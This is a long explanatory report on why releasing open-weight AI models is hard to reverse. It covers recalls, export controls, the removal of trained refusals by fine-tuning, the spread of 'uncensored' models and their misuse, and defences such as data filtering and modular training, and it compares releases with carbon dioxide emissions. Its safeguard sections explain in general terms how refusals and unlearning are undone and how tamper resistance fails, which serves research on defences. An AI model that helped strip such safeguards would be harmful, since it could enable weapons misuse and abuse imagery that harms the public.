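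Many models also need less powerful hardware than their size suggests. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer and performs relatively well. Other large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, so it can run tolerably fast from a computer's ordinary memory, without a data-centre processor. LM Studio lists a minimum of 65 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive desktop computer can have.

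Takedowns and hardware costs also tend to stop the same people. A teenager may not be able to find a deleted model or afford the processors to run it. A government, or a criminal group that earns millions from extortion, can probably do both. Combining the two barriers therefore adds less protection than it would if they stopped different people, and both are weakest against the people who could do the most damage.

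### Recall powers in the European Union and California

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models were originally due to begin in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them.

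The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A measure can meet this definition without ending the use of every copy, just as a carmaker can recall a faulty vehicle that some owners never bring in. The developer of an open-weight model could attempt something similar, for instance by telling its known business customers to stop using the model, but it could not reach every copy, even if it were fined.

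Other parts of the Act may reach further in practice, because national authorities can order companies in the EU to correct, withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk, whoever made the underlying model. An authority could stop a hospital software company from selling a product based on a withdrawn model, even if the model's developer were in China and ignored the Commission. Private users with their own copies would be much harder to find.

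California legislators faced the same limit when they wrote SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and shutting down the model and any derivatives that the developer controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

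Under this definition, a company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers, while everyone else's copies kept running. The shutdown clause would have been most useful for hosted models and models still in training. For open-weight models, the bill relied on requiring developers, before release, to assess whether a model or a derivative of it could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent this.

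### Export controls and bans

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical information people may send abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to its new hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, The National Law Review reports. *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, says the licence requirement was the first case of the government treating a frontier model itself, and not just the chips, as a controlled item.

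One unpublished letter made a model unavailable worldwide for 19 days. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the letter would not have stopped people who had copies. The power to shut off a model makes it easier to control in an emergency but less dependable for its users. The National Law Review notes that Chinese open models appeal to some businesses partly because no one in the United States can switch them off.

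US export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. The Biden administration kept to this principle in January 2025, when it issued a rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls* notes that the rule excluded open-weight models. Officials said the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time, so they did not exclude these models simply because enforcement would fail. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

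Since then, American politicians and officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* points out that it is unclear how a ban would apply to an American company that already runs a Chinese model on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative on a server in Europe. A government could write rules for each case, but it would need other countries' help to enforce the last one. MacCarthy accepts this and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation.

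A government has much more power over weights before they are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, an order from Beijing could have prevented their release. China's commerce ministry has reportedly discussed with Alibaba and other companies limits on transferring model weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A later Chinese proposal for new export controls alarmed foreign users. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but wants to make clear that it can.

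Such controls could block only future models and new versions of old ones. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

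## How do modified versions lose their safeguards, and can this be prevented?

Export controls and takedowns affect who can get a model's weights, but what the model will do for people who already have them depends on the safeguards its developer built in before release. Users can remove trained refusals with modest effort, and thousands of versions without them are free to download. The most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, but researchers have so far shown this to work only in fairly small models.

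### Why safeguards come off

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove, because anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave them out. Casper and colleagues still see value in publishing filters alongside the weights, presumably because careful users will keep them.

Refusals are part of the weights, so nobody can simply leave them out. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include virology papers and descriptions of cyberattacks. The developer then fine-tunes it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds to such requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and others that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Someone can remove the wrapper by fine-tuning the model again, which takes few examples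 because the model doesn't have to learn the subject, only to stop refusing.

Some researchers have tried to erase particular knowledge from finished models through further training, called unlearning, but this has mostly hidden the knowledge instead. According to the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

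A model's refusals can be removed without making it worse at anything else. OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

The safeguards of hosted models fail too. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures up to July 2025, which show that attackers who tried ten times with cleverly worded inputs still got past the defences about half the time. But a provider can then strengthen those defences, whereas a method that works on published weights will always work on those weights.

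### One skilled team is enough

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill. Once someone has done it and uploaded the altered model, anyone can download it as easily as the original and use it with almost no skill.

Volunteers divide the work in a way that makes this easier still, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and GitHub. At least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face published models whose safeguards they had removed. Another group of at least 1,011 accounts mostly compressed those models to run on ordinary computers, and only 24% of the first group also did this work. One of the busiest repackagers takes public requests. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so at half a byte per parameter their files would take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes.

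The cost of removing a safeguard is a poor guide to what each user has to spend. If a team spends $10,000 altering a model and 10,000 people download the result, the cost averages $1 per user, and the users don't have to pay even that.

This reasoning assumes that whoever alters the model is willing to share it. Many of the people who now publish altered models seem to be hobbyists, and 10a Labs found that 61% of these publishers had released just one. A safeguard that cost a million dollars to remove would deter nearly all of them. An intelligence agency or a criminal group might pay that much, but it would have little reason to share the altered model. So a safeguard that a rich attacker can defeat may still keep dangerous models from unskilled users, as long as nobody publishes or leaks an altered copy.

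### How many altered models there are

10a Labs found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from which someone had intentionally removed safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them 8,164 times, an average of 2.4 copies each, and had blended some of them with other models to make 547 more. That makes 12,182 altered models and copies. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the site had 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026, so about one in 220 was an altered model or copy.

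The true number could be higher, because 10a Labs searched mainly for telltale words in the models' names and descriptions and would have missed altered models that nobody had labelled. The search also did not cover ModelScope, private collections or models uploaded before 2024. The true number could also be lower, because an AI model sorted the search results and no person checked how often it was wrong.

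*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, counted 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month by March 2025. The two totals are similar but measure different things, because the earlier list includes models that had no safeguards to remove. Its most downloaded model was Mistral's own Mistral 7B, a base model that was never trained to refuse requests.

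Altering a model has also become easier. In late 2025 a programmer released free software that automates most of the work. By 10a Labs' count, volunteers produced about 89 original altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month over the following four and a half months. They alter whichever models are popular. American and European models, led by Meta's Llama, account for 57% of the altered versions, and Chinese models, led by Alibaba's Qwen, account for 38%.

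The alterations do not always remove a model's safeguards completely. A 2025 survey by B. A. Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that the modified models it tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The remaining refusals offer little protection, since a user can rephrase the question or try a different model.

### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of serious harm concerns image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues say the same, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Neither group estimates how many of these images would exist if every developer had kept its image model private. But offenders evidently prefer models they can alter and run unobserved, and a hosted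 service could have blocked their requests and closed their accounts. People can also copy the images, so in this case both the release and some of the harm are irreversible.

The evidence for language models is weaker, because it mostly concerns what people have built, not what they have done with it. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a language model without safeguards, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. An AI model made these judgements as well, again with no human check. The applications had an average of about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that few people had noticed most of them. The malicious applications are evidence of intent, but they do not show that anyone was harmed.

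Many people have lawful reasons to want models that don't refuse requests. Security testers need working attack code to check their clients' systems, and novelists may want scenes that a cautious model won't write. General chatbots were the largest category in the survey, at 37%. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned an altered model for its customers, and volunteers then repackaged it 73 times.

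The number of applications began to rise sharply in mid-2025, several months before the automated software increased the supply of altered models. 10a Labs attributes the rise to a service that lets people install a compressed model with a single command. If that is right, ease of installation matters more than the number of altered models, and hosting companies could do more by acting against a few major repackagers than by pursuing everyone who alters a model. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer carries one of those accounts, but 10a Labs says that account's work survives in copies that others made.

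### Safeguards lost by accident

Companies can remove a model's safeguards without meaning to. In joint guidance published in 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia warned businesses that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections even when it performs its tasks as well as before, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes would probably test whether it summarises the notes correctly, but might never ask it a dangerous question and so not discover that it no longer refuses to answer.

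Researchers have known since at least 2023 that modifying a model can accidentally remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous topics. The models were protected by circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. The protection quickly stopped working, and the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology rose again.

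Accidental loss is easier to fix than deliberate removal, because whoever holds the weights wants the safeguards to work. A company can test its model for refusals after every change, go back to the original weights if the safeguards have weakened, and add its own filters. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend filters and access limits that a company can update quickly, according to Help Net Security.

### Training a model to resist tampering

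Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove, even for an attacker who has the weights. One approach simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe through them. Circuit breaking is another, although it was not designed mainly for this purpose.

Researchers usually measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Developers often report that their defences survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the longest resistance that Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. Longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

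This gap exists partly because developers train their defences against a narrow range of attacks, while an outsider can try others. A defence that stops one fine-tuning attack may fail if the attacker slightly changes the settings. Attackers can also combine models or edit the weights directly, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant training against these methods.

Several hundred training steps are not much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether tamper resistance can meaningfully hinder misuse. They do not rule out fundamental limits to training safeguards into a model that has already been trained. If the model still contains the knowledge, someone may always find a cheap way to reach it.

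### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a model resists tampering better if it is never trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all of the text for some models, and for others they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

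The filter first compared each document with a list of specialist terms and approved it if it contained fewer than two of them, as more than 90% of documents did. A small language model could then read the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Many of these were probably harmless, but the trained model's scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

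The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as modifying viruses. The questions are safe to publish because they cover related science rather than weapons themselves. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of them right, so the team excluded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version that showed no options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

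To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps and used about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The team estimates that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with protection added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

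O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was cheap, and an attacker who can manage 100 training steps can probably manage many more. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training material. The questions and documents they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and material about real weapons would be harder to obtain. Nobody has measured how good the material needs to be, so it is unknown how much protection this gives.

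A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone supplies along with a question. The team gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This matters because many AI systems now search the web themselves. However, a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. The greatest danger would come from a model that finds and combines sources that its user could not, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model can do this in a subject it never learned.

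Filtering seems to work for technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works poorly for simple behaviour such as producing abusive text, which a model can piece together from almost any training text. Computer security is particularly difficult because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Filtering out that knowledge would make a model safer but less useful to programmers.

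### Modular training

Filtering removes the dangerous knowledge for every user, including the vaccine researchers who need it. To serve those researchers too, a developer would have to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both models from a single training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

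A method called GRAM adds a module, which is a small group of extra units, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the main part only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge should collect in the module. The developer can then delete the module and publish the rest of the model, while keeping the complete version on its own servers for approved laboratories.

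To measure how much knowledge survives deletion, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the subject equally well ÷ its total training

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a small trial with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one deleted topic it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. The ratio stays well above zero partly because a model not trained on a topic can still predict grammar and common words.

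The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering, which needed five times as much computing power to produce the same range of models. When half of the documents had no subject label, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average ratio on deleted subjects of 0.60 against 0.85, because unlabelled virology papers still tended to train the virology module. This could help in practice, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

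In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for deleted subjects fell as the models grew. This is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. The ratio fell because the ordinary models they are compared with improved even faster. A would-be attacker cares about how much help the model gives, rather than how it compares with an unpublished version.

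The test of tamper resistance was also much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method tested for comparison mostly failed. The team expects that an attacker with much more text or computing power would recover part of the knowledge, as they would from a filtered model.

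No developer is known to have published a model made this way. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with real tasks. Even so, in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, while also stressing how hard it is to apply guardrails to them.

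### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer cannot control how others will alter its model, but before deciding whether to release it, the developer can make and test the most dangerous version it can. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity using OpenAI's best internal methods. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

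The team compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

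The altered gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. But Wallace and colleagues had not given DeepSeek's model the same dangerous training, so the real difference was probably smaller. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI published the model.

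This is a better basis for a decision than testing only the safeguarded version that the developer intends to publish. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and had an interest in passing them. An attacker might also think of something that its researchers did not. The result applies to the methods and data of 2025, and the weights will still be available when both have improved.

The study also suggests that partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had cut several sources of biological text in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter removed nearly every document that might be relevant. A model trained on half of the papers on a subject can apparently learn most of what it would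 have learned from all of them.

As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of published results from this kind of pre-release test for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss. Other developers may run such tests privately, but most of their published reports describe only how the unmodified model behaves, which is of little use for judging what a modified version could do.

### What cannot be repaired after release

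Before release, a developer can change what the model knows. If a worst-case test goes badly, the developer can filter the data and train again, or delete a module if it used a method like GRAM. It can also keep the model on its own servers. The developer also has to decide which attackers to plan for. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify these attackers in advance, including their technical skill, money and available time. A safeguard that stops an amateur with a laptop may be useless against a government laboratory, so a test that doesn't specify the attacker can't show which of them the safeguard would stop.

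Releasing a corrected model does not change the copies people already have. Suppose a filter meant to remove biology papers from the training data missed important ones because they were in a language its designers had not considered. The developer could remove those papers and train a better model within months, but anyone who wanted the removed knowledge would keep using the old model.

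## How far does the comparison with carbon dioxide hold?

Emitting carbon dioxide and publishing model weights are both easy to do but hard to reverse, and both can harm people who had no part in the decision. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the two. Work that mentions both open models and carbon dioxide mostly measures emissions from the electricity that AI uses. Work that describes releases as irreversible, such as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), usually doesn't mention carbon dioxide.

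Climate scientists have calculated how long an emission lasts and estimated what it would cost to reverse, so the comparison can be tested in some detail. It is misleading in two ways. Carbon dioxide is easier to take back than a popular model's weights, at least in principle, and its harm is much more certain.

### How long carbon dioxide stays in the air

Carbon dioxide moves between the air, the ocean, and the plants and soils on land, and chemical reactions in the air do not destroy it. *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (Joos, Roth and colleagues, 2013) compared fifteen computer models of this movement. The standard experiment added 100 billion tonnes of carbon to the air all at once and tracked how much remained. The amount added equals 367 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about eight and a half years of human emissions at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes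 a year projected in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

Joos and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of the models:

share still in the air after t years = 0.2173 + 0.2240 × e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 × e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 × e^(−t/4.304)

At the start, the four terms add up to 1, because all of the gas is in the air. The last three then shrink at different speeds. The fastest falls to 37% of its value every 4.3 years, and the slowest takes 394 years. After 100 years the terms are 0.2173, 0.1738, 0.0183 and practically zero. They add up to 0.409, so about 41% of the gas is still in the air. The table gives this share at five dates, along with Joos and colleagues' best estimate of the warming that the 100 billion tonnes would cause.

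| Years after the emission | Share still in the air | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.6% | 0.19 °C |
| 50 | 48.7% | 0.19 °C |
| 100 | 40.9% | 0.18 °C |
| 500 | 28.0% | 0.15 °C |
| 1,000 | 23.5% | 0.14 °C |

The formula's terms do not correspond exactly to physical processes, but plants and the ocean surface take up carbon within years or decades, while the deep ocean takes centuries. By year 1,000, the ocean had absorbed 59% of the added carbon on average across the models, and the land 16%. The other 25%, give or take 9 percentage points, was still in the air, which is slightly more than the formula predicts.

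The constant term, 0.2173, represents the roughly one-fifth of the gas that stays in the air throughout the first 1,000 years, the only period the formula covers. After that, reactions with rocks and seabed sediments slowly remove the remaining gas, over anything from many thousands of years to about 100,000.

These shares also depend on what people emit later. The experiment held the background level of carbon dioxide at 389 parts per million, roughly where it stood in 2010. When Joos and colleagues ran one model with very high continuing emissions, more than 80% of the added gas was still in the air after 1,000 years. The ocean absorbs less carbon dioxide when it is warmer and already contains a lot of carbon. One country's emissions therefore last longer if other countries keep emitting.

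Some greenhouse gases disappear much sooner than carbon dioxide. Methane decays with a timescale of about 12 years, so less than 2% of an emission is left after 50 years. If newer models soon make an old one irrelevant, publishing it may have been more like emitting methane.

### Why warming persists after emissions stop

In the table, the share of the carbon dioxide still in the air drops by 61% between year 20 and year 1,000, but the warming drops by only about a quarter.

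The ocean is the main reason. It warms very slowly, so while carbon dioxide is rising, the surface stays cooler than it eventually would at that level of gas. After emissions stop, the ocean keeps warming, and the surface warms with it. Meanwhile, the ocean and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which has a cooling effect.

In the preprint *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects in ten large climate models. In each simulation, people emitted 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and then stopped. Fifty years later, the ocean's delayed warming had added about 0.22 °C on average, and the uptake of carbon dioxide had taken away about 0.23 °C. Sanderson and colleagues call this near-perfect balance a coincidence. Individual models disagree, and an earlier comparison found changes from −0.3 to +0.3 °C over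 the same period.

Temperatures could fall over longer periods. *Cooling after net zero* (Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung, 2025) projected that about 40% of the warming would disappear in the centuries after net zero, the point at which removals balance any remaining emissions. A later paper by Tarshish and others, described in the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026), estimates a fall of at least 0.6 °C if the world reaches net zero for all greenhouse gases this century and stays there. Much of the difference from older estimates comes from methane and other short-lived gases, whose effect fades.

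The Salata Institute notes that even then, seas would keep rising and becoming more acidic while the air cooled. Joos and colleagues estimate that their 100 billion tonnes of carbon would raise the sea by 1.8 centimetres after 100 years and 4.6 centimetres after 1,000, counting only the expansion of water as it warms. Removing the gas a century late would not immediately bring the sea back down, so with carbon dioxide too, reversing the release would not necessarily reverse the harm.

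### What removal costs

People already take carbon dioxide out of the air, mostly by planting and managing forests. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, put the total at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5% of what people emit. Only 2 million tonnes of this come from newer methods, such as biochar (charcoal that stores carbon in soil) and machines that filter the gas out of the air. A year of removal by these newer methods offsets about 30 minutes of fossil-fuel emissions, according to the geographer Julia Pongratz, quoted in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). The newer methods are growing by 40% a year, which Edwards and colleagues consider too slow to meet the world's climate targets.

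Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues (2026) report in *Costs and potentials* that forestry could remove carbon dioxide at scale for roughly $5 to $53 a tonne. Filtering the gas from the air and storing it underground costs about $400 to $2,500 a tonne today, but might cost $100 to $600 once companies do it on a scale of billions of tonnes. At $400 a tonne, filtering out all the carbon dioxide that people emitted in 2026 would cost about $17 trillion.

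The supply of clean energy and storage, as well as money, limits how much carbon dioxide filtering machines could remove. Estimates that allow for this supply range from 0.5 to 40 billion tonnes a year. Fuss and colleagues put the usable underground storage at perhaps 1,000 billion tonnes, enough for about 23 years of emissions at the current rate. Forests are cheaper but less secure, because a fire can put the carbon back into the air. Fossil-fuel emissions fell slightly in 2026, yet total emissions rose, and dpa-AFX attributes the rise mainly to burning peatlands and damaged forests in equatorial Asia.

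### Removing gas and deleting copies

Removing one tonne of carbon dioxide from the air has the same effect as removing any other. An airline can therefore cancel out a flight's emissions by paying someone to remove the same amount of gas anywhere on Earth, without finding the molecules its engines released. A developer who wants to recall a model has to find the copies of that particular model, because deleting a different one would not help.

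The effect of the gas also shrinks in proportion to the amount removed. If someone could immediately remove 99% of the emission in the table, the warming after 20 years would be about 0.002 °C instead of 0.19 °C. If a developer eliminated 99% of a model's copies, anyone who could reach a remaining copy would still have the whole model, and it would work as well as the original. This difference matters most for harms that one person could cause alone.

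Emitted carbon dioxide also differs from model weights in that it becomes diluted. The 100 billion tonnes of carbon in the experiment would add only 47 molecules of carbon dioxide to every million molecules of air, and separating out such a dilute gas takes a lot of energy. But the total doesn't grow by itself, and the ocean and land absorb about 40% of it within 20 years. No similar natural process removes copies of model weights, and people can keep making more.

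In these respects, a release is harder to reverse than an emission. With enough money and decades to do it, a group of governments could in principle remove a year's emissions from the air. But they couldn't be sure of buying back every copy of a popular model, however much they spent, because an owner could sell one copy and secretly keep another.

### Adding up emissions and releases

Global warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as one of the most robust results in climate modelling. It holds because two effects roughly cancel out. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But the ocean and land also absorb a smaller share of emissions, so more of each emitted tonne stays in the air.

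It makes little difference when a tonne of carbon dioxide enters the air or who emits it. Joos and colleagues estimate that a billion tonnes adds about 0.0005 °C after 20 years, so the emissions of 2026 would add about 0.02 °C. Governments can also work with a carbon budget. According to dpa-AFX, the world can emit at most another 150 billion tonnes to limit long-term warming to 1.5 °C, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

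Model releases do not add up as carbon dioxide emissions do, because the first model with a new dangerous ability may make a great difference, while a second with the same ability may add little. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement on judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Zhang gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested in 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Someone who already had one of those open models would have gained little in this field from gpt-oss-120b.

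A budget for releases would make no sense either, because fifty weak models do not add up to one strong model. A limit of fifty releases a year might be far too strict or far too lenient, depending on the models.

The common excuse that others will do it anyway is also weaker for carbon dioxide than for model weights. Every tonne emitted adds to the warming, so an oil company's emissions do harm even if its competitors emit too. A developer can argue with some justification that releasing its model does no harm if the model is no better than those already available, but it has to be right about that comparison, including after outsiders have altered the model.

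### Gas needs no user

Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever people do next, but model weights have no effect until someone runs them, so other people have more opportunities to prevent harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) considers measures that could help at different points between an AI system and the harm it might cause. For instance, a bank that telephones customers before large transfers can stop a fraud even if a model wrote a perfectly convincing email. The paper argues that without such adaptation, restricting openness is the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models.

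People also adapt to climate change, for example by building sea walls, but these only limit the damage from warming that has already happened. With an open model, other people may be able to prevent a harmful event entirely. Some open models will never cause any harm, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming.

Human users also make the harm from a model harder to predict. A criminal who finds one method blocked may ask the model for another, whereas a flood does not adapt when engineers raise a wall. New tools can also make the model more useful to such a person, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after a release can give a model much greater abilities than the developer's tests revealed. Physicists can forecast the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide for a thousand years, with a margin of error. Nobody can do this for a published model,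 because its effect depends on what millions of people decide to do with it.

### Billions of emitters and a few dozen developers

Emissions in 2026 average about 5 tonnes per person. By the estimates of Joos and colleagues, 5 tonnes warms the planet by about three trillionths of a degree. Hardly anyone can noticeably change the climate alone, and a climate treaty could still achieve nearly all of its aims if a few small countries ignored it.

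By contrast, probably no more than a few dozen companies can train a model close to the best available, and any of them can decide alone to publish its model. This makes releases easier to regulate than emissions in one way, because a government can deal individually with each company in its territory.

But a single holdout does much more damage with model weights than with emissions. If ten countries emit equal amounts of carbon dioxide and nine of them stop, emissions fall by 90%. If ten developers have equally capable models and only one publishes its weights, anyone can download the ability that the other nine withheld. Both situations tempt people to let others make the sacrifice, but a country's cuts still help when others don't join in, whereas one release can make every other developer's restraint almost pointless.

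The number of developers is also growing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research showing that, since 2023, the number of organisations that publish models has grown faster than the number that keep them closed. Most of these organisations do not work at the frontier, but regulators would need the agreement of each one that reaches it. Once a company publishes its weights, regulators have to deal with everyone who has a copy.

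### A by-product and a product

People burn coal to get electricity, and carbon dioxide is a waste product. If a power company can produce the same electricity without emitting carbon dioxide, its customers lose nothing. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are already meeting two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand.

Users of an open model want the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues list benefits of making them available, including research, innovation and a better chance that outsiders will find a model's flaws. A hosted version can provide some of these benefits, but a developer cannot let people download a model without releasing its weights.

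This is why a target of zero makes sense for net emissions but much less sense for releases. Even *Superintelligence Strategy*, which considers it irresponsible to publish a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, accepts that publication has clear benefits. It recommends weighing the risks and benefits of each release rather than always making weights public.

The two cases also differ in how long the benefits last. The electricity from a tonne of coal is used once, while the warming continues for centuries. An open model can stay useful for as long as people run it, whatever happens to its developer. Permanence lets a hospital keep using its copy, just as it lets a criminal, so it does not count only against publication.

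### Open-source software and a free bomb

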